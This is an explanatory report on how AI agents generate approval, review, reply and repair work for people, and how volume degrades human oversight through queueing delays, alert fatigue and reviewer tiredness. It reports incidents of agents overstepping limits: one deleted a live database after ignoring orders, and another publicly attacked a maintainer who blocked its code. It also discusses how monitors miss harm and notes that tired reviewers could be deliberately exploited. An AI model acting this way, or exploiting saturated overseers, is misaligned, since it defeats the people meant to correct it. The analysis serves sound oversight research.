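# The work that AI agents create for people, and what it does to human oversight

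## How agents' actions become work for people

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with little or no human direction between them. It might run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or place orders. Most current agents join a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. This creates a loop, which a chatbot that gives one answer and stops does not have. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes the loop as planning, acting and observing, repeated as the task goes on.

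An agent can run for hours with nobody watching, but much of what it does still needs a person's attention. Someone has to approve an action, read finished work, answer a message or fix a mistake. Induced load is the human work that an agent's actions create.

An overseer is a person whose duties include approving, reviewing, correcting or stopping what an agent does. Many overseers do this alongside other work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the ordinary user of an agent now has to get something done with it while also judging whether its steps are safe.

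Oversight quality is how well the checking works, and it has three measures: the share of harmful actions that overseers catch, the share of items that anyone checks, and the depth of each check. These can move in different directions. A person who glances at every item may catch no harmful actions, and one who studies a single item in fifty leaves the rest unchecked. The share of harmful actions caught matters most and is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how many the overseers missed. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the real items and counting how many the overseers catch.

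### The routes back to a person

With an approval prompt, the agent stops before a particular step, such as deleting a folder, and asks for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each developer faces dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, and users approve 97 per cent of the prompts. In August 2026 the company began moving individual and team plans to an automated check, which falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

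Answering a single prompt takes a few seconds, but prompts become a burden because there are many of them and they interrupt other work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats every escalation, or case that an automated system passes to a person for a decision, as using up some of a limited supply of attention.

People also have to review the work an agent has finished. In programming this is usually a pull request, a proposed change to a body of code that someone reviews before it is added. Anthropic says that at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents run overnight and leave pull requests for engineers to review by morning. Anthropic also reports about 25 per cent more pull requests from team and enterprise users who adopted the automated check. People who are interrupted less while agents work can therefore have more to review afterwards.

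Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company. The developers talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight, and few watched an agent while it ran. Reviewing an agent's code was slow partly because the developers had not written it and understood it only superficially. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer feels obliged to read all of it again, and one task can require four or five reviews.

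The same developers also worked before the agent started, writing standing instructions, listing forbidden actions, and drafting plans with the agent. Strictly, this is not induced load, since no agent has acted yet. But developers do it largely to reduce later review and repair, so review time may fall partly because they spend more time preparing.

Of the ways an agent's actions create work for people, replies are the one its owner controls least. An agent that emails people, comments on a website or reports a software fault will get replies, and a person will have to deal with some of them. The recipients determine how many replies arrive and when.

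Some of this work reaches people as tickets and alerts from software. A ticket is a recorded request for somebody to look into something, and an agent can file tickets far faster than people can close them. Alerts may also come from separate systems that monitor the agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reading every flagged transcript, at one minute each, would occupy some forty full-time staff. Frontier AI companies often have AI agents do a first pass before any person looks, which may be a sensible way to choose the 50. An outsider can learn very little from a count of alerts about how much work people did or how well they checked.

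Repair is the work of undoing what went wrong. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* reproduces a complaint from a user of the coding service Replit, whose agent repeatedly ignored orders to leave the code alone and then deleted the live database. Most repair is more mundane. A developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed wanted to make a change about as small as adjusting a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" figuring out code that an agent had written. A team that logs a lot of repair may have error-prone agents, or may simply be good at noticing errors.

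### Load on the organisation and load on outsiders

Agents can also create work for people outside the organisation that runs them, who did not choose to run the agents, don't get the benefit and can't slow them down. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a well-known software engineer, was displeased to receive an unsolicited thank-you email from an agent. The programmer Simon Willison traced the email to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents open-ended goals. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness.

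Other recipients have described similar mail. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) reported a sharp increase in promotional email, which he takes to come from prompts like "Find 500 people", with a customised message for each. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier printed a message signed by an agent. It described a marketplace for agents' labour at length and asked for nothing, but still took someone time to read. These anecdotes come from people with well-known addresses who publish often, so they show that mail from agents can create work for people but are little evidence of how common this is.

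Most outsiders have no oversight role, so they lose some time and delete the message. Maintainers of open-source software are an exception, because they check strangers' contributions and decide which ones enter a project. AI Weirdness recounts how an agent submitted code to a Python project that did not accept AI-generated contributions and, after the maintainer Scott Shambaugh blocked it, published a blog post calling him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Dealing with this leaves a maintainer less time to check everything else. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the underlying imbalance, in which submitters can easily increase their output while the capacity to review it grows slowly. An organisation's own records will not include any of this work, because people outside the organisation do it.

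### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent sends 500 emails a day for a small company, and an employee spends 10 seconds approving each draft. Six per cent of the emails, or 30, get a reply, and a fifth of those replies each take 5 minutes of a person's time.

| Work | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approving drafts (10 seconds each) | 83 minutes | 13.9 hours |
| Handling replies (6 a day per agent, 5 minutes each) | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
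| Total per day | 113 minutes | 18.9 hours |

One agent creates just under two hours of work a day for the company's staff. Ten create about 19 hours, more than two people's full-time work. Suppose the company leaves the job with one employee who works eight hours a day. The employee spends five hours on the replies, because customers are waiting, which leaves three hours for 5,000 drafts, or about two seconds per draft. A human still approves every draft, and the records look the same as they did with one agent.

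The company could also abolish the approvals. The load from ten agents would then drop from 19 hours to five, but nobody would check the drafts. So a fall in induced load may mean less oversight. The load also depends heavily on the 10 seconds spent on each draft, which is enough to skim it but hardly enough to check a fact in it. At a minute per draft, approving one agent's drafts would by itself fill a working day.

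The table doesn't count the time of the people who receive the emails. If each recipient spends 10 seconds deciding what to do, each agent takes up another 83 minutes of outsiders' time a day.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People suspected that automation could make the remaining human work harder long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

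Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log does not help much either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more serious problem is that the company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way "an impossible task".

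Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once controlled the plant smoothly by hand may overcorrect after a long spell of monitoring and make things worse. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, because people recall best what they use often. They lack a current picture of the plant as well. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this. The operator must also take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the monitors of her day relied on skills they had gained as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest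 investment in training.

Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper relies on early studies of people who use AI. Bainbridge's argument also fits AI agents only partly. Her operator watches a quiet panel, whereas somebody who answers a hundred prompts a day is kept busy, so the half-hour limit does not directly apply to that person. She even allowed that frequent alarms would keep operators in practice, but she meant practice in controlling the plant and thinking about it, and clicking "approve" gives little of either. Her point about fading skill seems to apply better, at least to programmers who review code all day and have stopped writing it.

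Bainbridge briefly mentions a study in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### Automation bias, alert fatigue and oversight saturation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a reviewer may see a failing test but approve the change anyway because the agent reported success in its summary. The bias doesn't require a heavy workload and can affect even the first item a person reviews that day.

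Alert fatigue does depend on volume. People respond less to warnings when they receive many of them and most are unimportant. Bainbridge came close to this idea when she wrote that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators. Approval fatigue is the same decline in response among people who answer many approval prompts. Part of the decline is reasonable. If 99 warnings in 100 are false, dismissing them quickly is a good use of time, except when the warning is real. Cutting the number of prompts might cure fatigue but would leave automation bias unchanged.

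Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for the condition in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention. They expect it to produce automation bias and reflexive approval, then disengagement, and eventually the loss of the skills that oversight needs. They also warn that saturation can set in long before any visible failure, and suggest tracking measures such as the age of the approval queue, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. They draw on earlier research into these mechanisms and report no new measurements. The term is convenient, but it combines a cause with its supposed effects, and whether the volume of agents' work has those effects is disputed.

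### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

European law already relies on people being able to do this job. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent does not fall into it merely by being an agent. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers can do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

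- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output too much, which the law names as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt

Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The article sets no limit on how many items one overseer may handle and no minimum time for a check, and it does not mention fatigue. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that such rules assume reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, whatever the volume. It also argues that review becomes nominal once the volume persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. The employee with two seconds per draft could be fully aware of automation bias and still have no time to guard against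 it.

The article does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

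### Three claims to test

People who worry about agents and oversight often fail to separate three claims. The first is that agents now create more work for people. Evidence for this would be a rise in the hours that people, including outsiders, spend on approvals, reviews, replies, alerts and repairs. A rise in the number of pull requests or emails is weaker evidence, because people may ignore the extra items or let software handle them.

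Another claim is that overseers now check agents' work less thoroughly, either reviewing a smaller share of items or giving each one less attention. A heavier workload does not always cause this, since an organisation can hire reviewers or slow its agents down. Checking can also become less thorough while the workload stays the same, for example when a company stops asking for approvals.

The last claim is that more harm gets through. Less thorough human checking would not cause this if the agents made fewer mistakes or an automatic check caught more of them. Harm can also grow when agents take more actions, even if checking stays just as good. If one action in a hundred is harmful and overseers catch 80 per cent of the harmful ones, they miss two in 1,000 actions and 20 in 10,000.

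## What models of queues and attention predict

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how much work a reviewer can take on before delays become unmanageable. It applies to oversight with little change, since approval prompts, pull requests and alerts wait for a reviewer as customers wait for a clerk. The theory covers how long items wait, but not how well the reviewer checks them. To predict that, researchers have to add assumptions about human attention, and several of the predictions below depend on assumptions they did not test.

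### Delay and utilisation

The most general result is Little's law, L = λW. L is the average number of items in the system, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive per hour, and W is the average number of hours between an item's arrival and the decision on it. If eight pull requests arrive an hour and each takes half an hour to get a decision, four are in the system on average. *Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, a textbook chapter, derives the law from the total time all items spend in the system over a long period. Dividing that total by the number of items gives W, and dividing it by the length of the period gives L, so L equals W times the arrival rate. Little (1961) proved the law for any queue in a steady state with finite averages in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*. It holds regardless of the order in which the reviewer takes the items or how long each one needs. A manager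 can therefore estimate the average delay by dividing the number of open items by the rate at which new ones arrive.

Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's working capacity that incoming work takes up. Predicting delay from utilisation requires assumptions about how items arrive and how long checks take. In the simplest model, one reviewer checks items that arrive independently at random, and most checks are short but a few are long. If the reviewer can handle μ items an hour and λ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. The table applies this formula to a reviewer who can handle 10 items an hour.

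| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average items in the system | Items that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 15 minutes | 1.5 | 2% |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | 90% | 60 minutes | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 120 minutes | 19 | 61% |

Between the top and bottom rows, arrivals rise by a little over half and the delay rises eightfold. This happens because a reviewer cannot use a quiet spell to check items that have not arrived. When a cluster of items arrives, the reviewer can clear the backlog only in time not needed for new items, which at 95 per cent utilisation averages three minutes an hour. The figures are long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts every morning with an empty queue would not reach a two-hour average delay by the evening.

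Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which the average wait before a check begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × the average check time.

Here ρ (rho) is utilisation and c² measures how much check times vary around their average. The table assumes c² is 1. If every check took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0, and the 60 minutes in the third row would fall to 33. If c² were 3, it would be 114 minutes. Waits are also longer when work arrives in bursts, as it would if agents worked overnight and left everything to be checked in the morning.

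By the same formula, AI can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but in 15 per cent of cases an error gets past the review and comes back later as rework, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Task times also vary much more with AI, with a c² of 1.25 against 0.10 for manual work. If a task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is close to its limit, so saving nine minutes a task matters more, and the average wait is about five hours by hand and three with AI. Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the effect and did not take them from a real team.

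They also work out when AI can help an overloaded team keep up. Review and expected rework must take less time than doing the task by hand, and the team must send enough tasks to the AI. If 1.1 of these hour-long tasks arrive per hour, the team must send at least 61 per cent of them. The model assumes that the number of tasks stays the same, but people will probably start more tasks when starting one takes little effort. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, this team falls behind even when AI drafts everything.

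### When more arrives than people can check

Suppose 12 items an hour reach a reviewer who can check 10. The backlog grows by 16 items in an eight-hour day and by 80 in a five-day week, which is a full day's work for the reviewer. Unless the organisation adds reviewers or slows its agents, it can let the backlog grow, shorten the checks, leave some items unchecked or hand some of the checking to a machine. Shortening each check from six minutes to five would let the reviewer check 12 items an hour, but the queue would still tend to grow, because the reviewer is idle during lulls and can't make up that time later. At four and a half minutes a check, the average time from arrival to decision settles at 45 minutes.

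A backlog of this kind can grow as agents become more productive. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team of people and agents in which agents escalate questions to people. It computes the escalation queue in each work period as the previous queue plus new escalations minus those that people resolved. New escalations rise in proportion to the work that agents complete. They rise further as technical debt (flaws and shortcuts left in the code) builds up, so sloppy work leads to more questions later.

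An organisation can protect its reviewers by capping how much it sends them. *Flow-by-Flow* proves that this limits the reviewers' load but not the delay, because everything above the cap has to wait or be turned away. If submissions grow at a steady rate and capacity does not, the share the organisation admits must shrink towards zero at the same rate to keep the backlog bounded. If submissions double every year, reviewers who could read everything at the start could read only an eighth of the new submissions after three years.

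Whether a delayed answer is dangerous depends on what the agent does while it waits. If the agent stops, the delay mostly wastes time. If it has already acted, the answer must come while somebody can still undo the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling agents as they run, bases the time allowed for a human response on how long the action can be undone. The last column of the table gives the share of decisions that come too late when people can reverse an action only within an hour.

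Even reviewers who are not tired or biased may sensibly shorten some checks and skip others. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance π that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. Time spent on one draft delays everything else in the queue, and θ is the harm from that delay per hour of review. K is the harm from an error that gets through, and κ is the rate at which review reduces the chance of missing one. The reviewer should skip any draft for which π is below θ/(κK), and spend (1/κ) × log(κKπ/θ) hours on each of the others. As the queue gets busier, θ rises, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest.

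In the numerical example, drafts that look risky become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. The chance of error above which a draft gets checked rises from about 11 per cent to 33 per cent. A draft with a 30 per cent chance of error would therefore get about half an hour of review before the change and none after it.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar result for software that gives each case a risk score and sends those above a cutoff to a person. They prove that the optimal policy never lowers the cutoff as the human queue grows, so the software may decide cases that it would have sent to a person when the queue was shorter. They then add a safety limit on the errors that automated cases may cause, so some cases must always go to a person. If those cases arrive faster, on average, than the team can review them, every policy either breaks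 the safety limit or lets the queue grow without end.

The average review load has to include periods when the AI performs badly. Suppose a team can review 10 cases an hour. To stay within the safety limit, it must review 8 an hour for three quarters of the time and 20 an hour for the remaining quarter, when the AI is less reliable. The average is 11 an hour, so the team will fall behind in the long run, even though the required rate is usually below its capacity.

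The two papers reach different conclusions about worsening AI output because they model different kinds of deterioration. Wang and Rachev find that the cutoff should fall, so that people see more cases. In their model, the same risk score now indicates a greater danger, and they assume that this outweighs the extra congestion. Bartolucci and Vivo find that reviewers skip more. In their example, each score means what it did before, but high scores are more common, so only the congestion has changed. An organisation whose agents deteriorate will probably face both effects at once, and the models do not show which is larger.

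### Rare harms among many alarms

Most agent actions are harmless, which makes the few harmful ones hard to pick out. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. An automatic filter has a hit rate of 90 per cent, so it flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions. Its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, so it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. A person receives about 509 items, of which 1.8 per cent are harmful. When an event is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false-alarm rate looks low, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out for coding agents.

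In the next table, the hit rate stays at 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate varies. The reviewer again spends six minutes on each item.

| False-alarm rate | Items sent to a person | Share that are harmful | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 1.8% | 51 hours |
| 1% | 109 | 8.3% | 11 hours |
| 0.1% | 19 | 47% | 2 hours |

Improving the hit rate barely changes what the reviewer sees. A filter that caught all 10 harmful actions at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would send 510 items, of which 2 per cent would be harmful. Safer agents would do less harm overall, but harmful items would also be rarer among those flagged. If one action in 10,000 were harmful instead of 10, only about one flagged item in 550 would be harmful.

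Even the poorest filter in the table is useful, because without it the reviewer would have to spend 1,000 hours checking all 10,000 actions to find the same few harmful ones. But a reviewer who approved all 509 flagged items without reading them would be right more than 98 per cent of the time, and an organisation that judged reviewers by their share of correct decisions would hardly notice that the items had not been read. The hit rate of the whole system is the filter's hit rate multiplied by the reviewer's, so if the reviewer catches two thirds of the 9 harmful items that arrive, the system catches 6 out of 10.

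### Reviewers who tire

The queueing models above treat attention as constant, so that a six-minute check is as good at the end of a long session as at the start. Emre Turan, an independent researcher, drops this assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and argues that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. In this model a reviewer's reliability depends on ℓ, the number of items reviewed so far:

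r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of items a reviewer can handle before attention starts to fall. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to that point, and each further item lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. If C is 25, reliability is 50 per cent at the 50th item and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

Turan combined this formula with an automatic guard for coding agents. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Dangerous actions can get through because the guard misses them or because a tired reviewer approves them. With a lower threshold, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer has more to read.

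| Capacity (C) | Safest share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy is for the guard to escalate 64 per cent of the 125 actions, which lets 42 per cent of the danger through. Escalating everything lets 57 per cent through. The reviewer sees 15 actions after reaching the floor under the safest policy, and 60 under full escalation. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty would escalate almost everything, partly because Turan sets the penalty for letting through one of the worst actions at 50 times the penalty for a needless prompt.

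This result comes from a formula in which Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it in people. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study of real reviewers as the next step. The 125 actions are mostly hard cases, and one author labelled them. By those labels, 83 of the 125, or two thirds, needed approval or blocking, but dangerous actions would be far rarer in ordinary use. To estimate how much people disagree about risk, Turan compared three AI personas told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Turan also notes that somebody could deliberately exploit a tired reviewer.

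Under the formula, full escalation is harmful only because staffing is fixed and the reviewer takes actions in the order they arrive. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could divide the 125 actions among themselves and catch every dangerous one. With a single reviewer, escalating an extra action does harm by using up attention before a more dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer took the actions with the highest risk scores first, extra items would go to the back of the queue and could not affect earlier decisions. More escalation would then always catch at least as much danger, since even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of it. Sorting does not solve the problem for live approval prompts, because the agent needs an answer immediately and cannot wait its turn.

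Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their curve has a different shape, with performance first improving as the person warms up and then declining along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one version, accuracy starts at 90 per cent, climbs to 100 and can fall as low as 70. They took the shape from psychology research and simulated the people, who in the model recover only between sessions. If warming up matters in practice, a reviewer who sees an occasional item may do worse than one with a modest, steady supply. Turan's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes the reviewer is perfect from the first item.

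People's performance does seem to drift, though not always in the direction these models assume. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from about 83 per cent early in the morning to 72 per cent later in the morning. They were raising more false alarms, whereas the tired reviewer in Turan's model approves too much. Mou and colleagues also found nine people whose accuracy in labelling everyday images dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks. They picked these nine because of the drop, so the finding does not show how common such drops are. They add that a decline need not be steady, since a person may recover after lunch or a walk.

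### Reports that tell the reader less

Too many reports can do harm even when the person reading them never gets tired. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled how banks report suspected money laundering to the government. A bank monitors a transaction, receives an imperfect signal of whether it is suspicious, and decides whether to file a report. The government then decides how hard to investigate. If the government proves money laundering in a transaction the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it does not fine the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

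With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor transactions. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only the suspicious ones. With very high fines, it reports every transaction, because even one that looks innocent might turn out to be a crime, and the government then learns nothing from receiving a report.

A hypothetical example shows what the government loses when a bank reports every transaction. Suppose 10 per cent of transactions are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 80 per cent of the time. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, it reports 26 per cent of transactions, and 31 per cent of those are money laundering, compared with 3 per cent of the rest, so investigators know where to look. If the bank reports everything, each report has a 10 per cent chance of involving money laundering, which investigators already knew. In Takáts's model, the prosecution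 rate then falls to what it would be with no reports at all, even though the reports still cost money.

He argued that this matched events in the United States, where fines and reports had risen over the previous decade while prosecutions had fallen and estimates of the amount laundered were stable. But many other things could have reduced prosecutions. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found a more encouraging pattern in Italy, where banks filed more reports after inspections and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Both findings can be right, because in the model stronger enforcement improves reporting up to a point and damages it only beyond that.

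A company that sells AI agents may be in the bank's position. Customers will blame it for a disaster that its agent did not ask about, but will seldom complain about a single needless prompt, so it has a reason to make the agent prompt too often. Takáts recommended lower fines and a fee for each report, so that the bank would bear some of the cost of a false alarm. His result depends on the bank being unable to say how suspicious a transaction is. Software that sends a risk score with each escalation can avoid much of the loss if the scores are accurate and the reviewer uses them.

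### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can run at a time. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person needs to set it going again. One robot takes up IE/(IE + NT) of a person's time, and fan-out is the inverse, (IE + NT)/IE. An agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up a fifth of a person's time, so the fan-out is 5.

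Making the agent more independent does not always raise this number. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic, and these take so long to write that the person gains nothing. They also expect each interaction to become harder as robots are added, because the person has to remember what each one is doing.

A fan-out of 5 is an upper limit, at which the person is busy every minute. Agents do not ask for help on a schedule, so two will sometimes need it at the same time and one will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added this waiting time to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, making it NT/(IE + waiting time) + 1. If the agent in the example also waits 5 minutes each time it needs help, fan-out drops from 5 to 3.

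An experiment then measured the waits. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions, with one of four levels of automation. Operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem once they had started on it. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another one, but an average of 264 seconds when the operator failed to notice that they needed attention. These unnoticed delays made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. Including the waits cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the level of automation. Operators whose software recommended ways to avoid busy periods did badly, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and stopped watching the drones. Only three people used each level of automation,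 so the differences between levels are uncertain.

An agent that stops and asks for approval avoids this kind of delay because it reports its own problem. An agent that confidently continues in the wrong direction doesn't report the problem, so the drone results are a better guide to its effects than a count of prompts.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At that level, one person could run three or four of the agents in the example instead of five. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) tested the link between workload and inattention on 74 people. Vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier, and a simulation that included this relationship predicted performance better than one without it.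 This supports part of Turan's assumption, that load itself can reduce attention, although the study measured how busy people were, not how many items they had already seen. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) introduced a model that they report is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

Fan-out can be a misleading target for oversight. In the example, cutting each interaction from five minutes to one raises fan-out from 5 to 21, whether the person has become more skilled or has stopped reading.

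### What would test these predictions

The queueing predictions are the easiest to test. An organisation needs to record when each item arrived, when somebody opened it and when it was decided, and to trace any later rework back to the original item. Averages are not enough, because a few very long cases can account for most of the delay. Reid and colleagues would also record approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule an agent. A fall in how often they do so is ambiguous on its own, because the cause could be better agents or less careful reviewers.

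Measuring how many harmful actions get through is much harder. In the earlier example, one harmful action remains among the roughly 9,490 that the filter passed. A random sample of 500 would have a 5 per cent chance of including it. The planted errors that Reid and colleagues recommend would therefore have to be added before the filter as well as among the items it escalates.

To find out whether reviewers tire, an organisation would have to plant errors at random throughout each session and record misses and false alarms separately. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent takes roughly 80 planted errors early in sessions and another 80 late in them. If one item in 50 is a plant, that means reviewing 8,000 items. Planting more would speed this up, but reviewers would come to expect errors and might look harder than usual. The records should also include breaks and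 the time of day, because the number of items reviewed cannot show whether a reviewer did worse because of a long session or because of the time of day. Ordinary records are a poor substitute for planted errors because, as Mou and colleagues note, a system gets feedback on whether a person was right only for the items it sent to that person, and that feedback may be late, wrong or missing.

To test Takáts's prediction, researchers would need to record how suspicious each item looked when the software flagged it, then check whether a flag still predicts harm as the number of flags rises. To test Turan's claim, they would need to vary the share of actions escalated while keeping the number of reviewers and their hours fixed. They would also have to count all the planted harm that gets through, including what the guard allowed without escalating. If the claim is right, the total should fall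 at first as escalation increases and then rise.

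## Experiments on people who approve, watch and check

A study Anthropic published in August 2026 directly tests whether people stop a coding agent from doing something dangerous. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, the software behind Claude Code's automated check.

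The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
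| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it let through. Some commands were probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

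### How much of this is fatigue

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5 per cent of the time. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The decline explains few of the misses, even though the blocking rate fell by more than two thirds, as people who worry about approval fatigue would expect. If all 1,053 testers had performed as well as the early group, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4 per cent. Among people who had answered 50 prompts, 95 of every 100 dangerous commands got through, compared with about 83 of every 100 at the start.

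In Turan's model, a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20 per cent. The testers started below that minimum, at 17 per cent. If people in ordinary work are similar, keeping reviewers fresh by cutting the number of prompts would at best raise the catch rate from 5 per cent to 17. Fewer prompts might help in other ways, for example by making each one seem more important, but comparing early and late prompts in the same kind of session cannot show that. The early figure may also include longer-lasting fatigue, because testers who have clicked "approve" thousands of times at work may already be doing so out of habit when a session starts.

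### Reasons to doubt the figures

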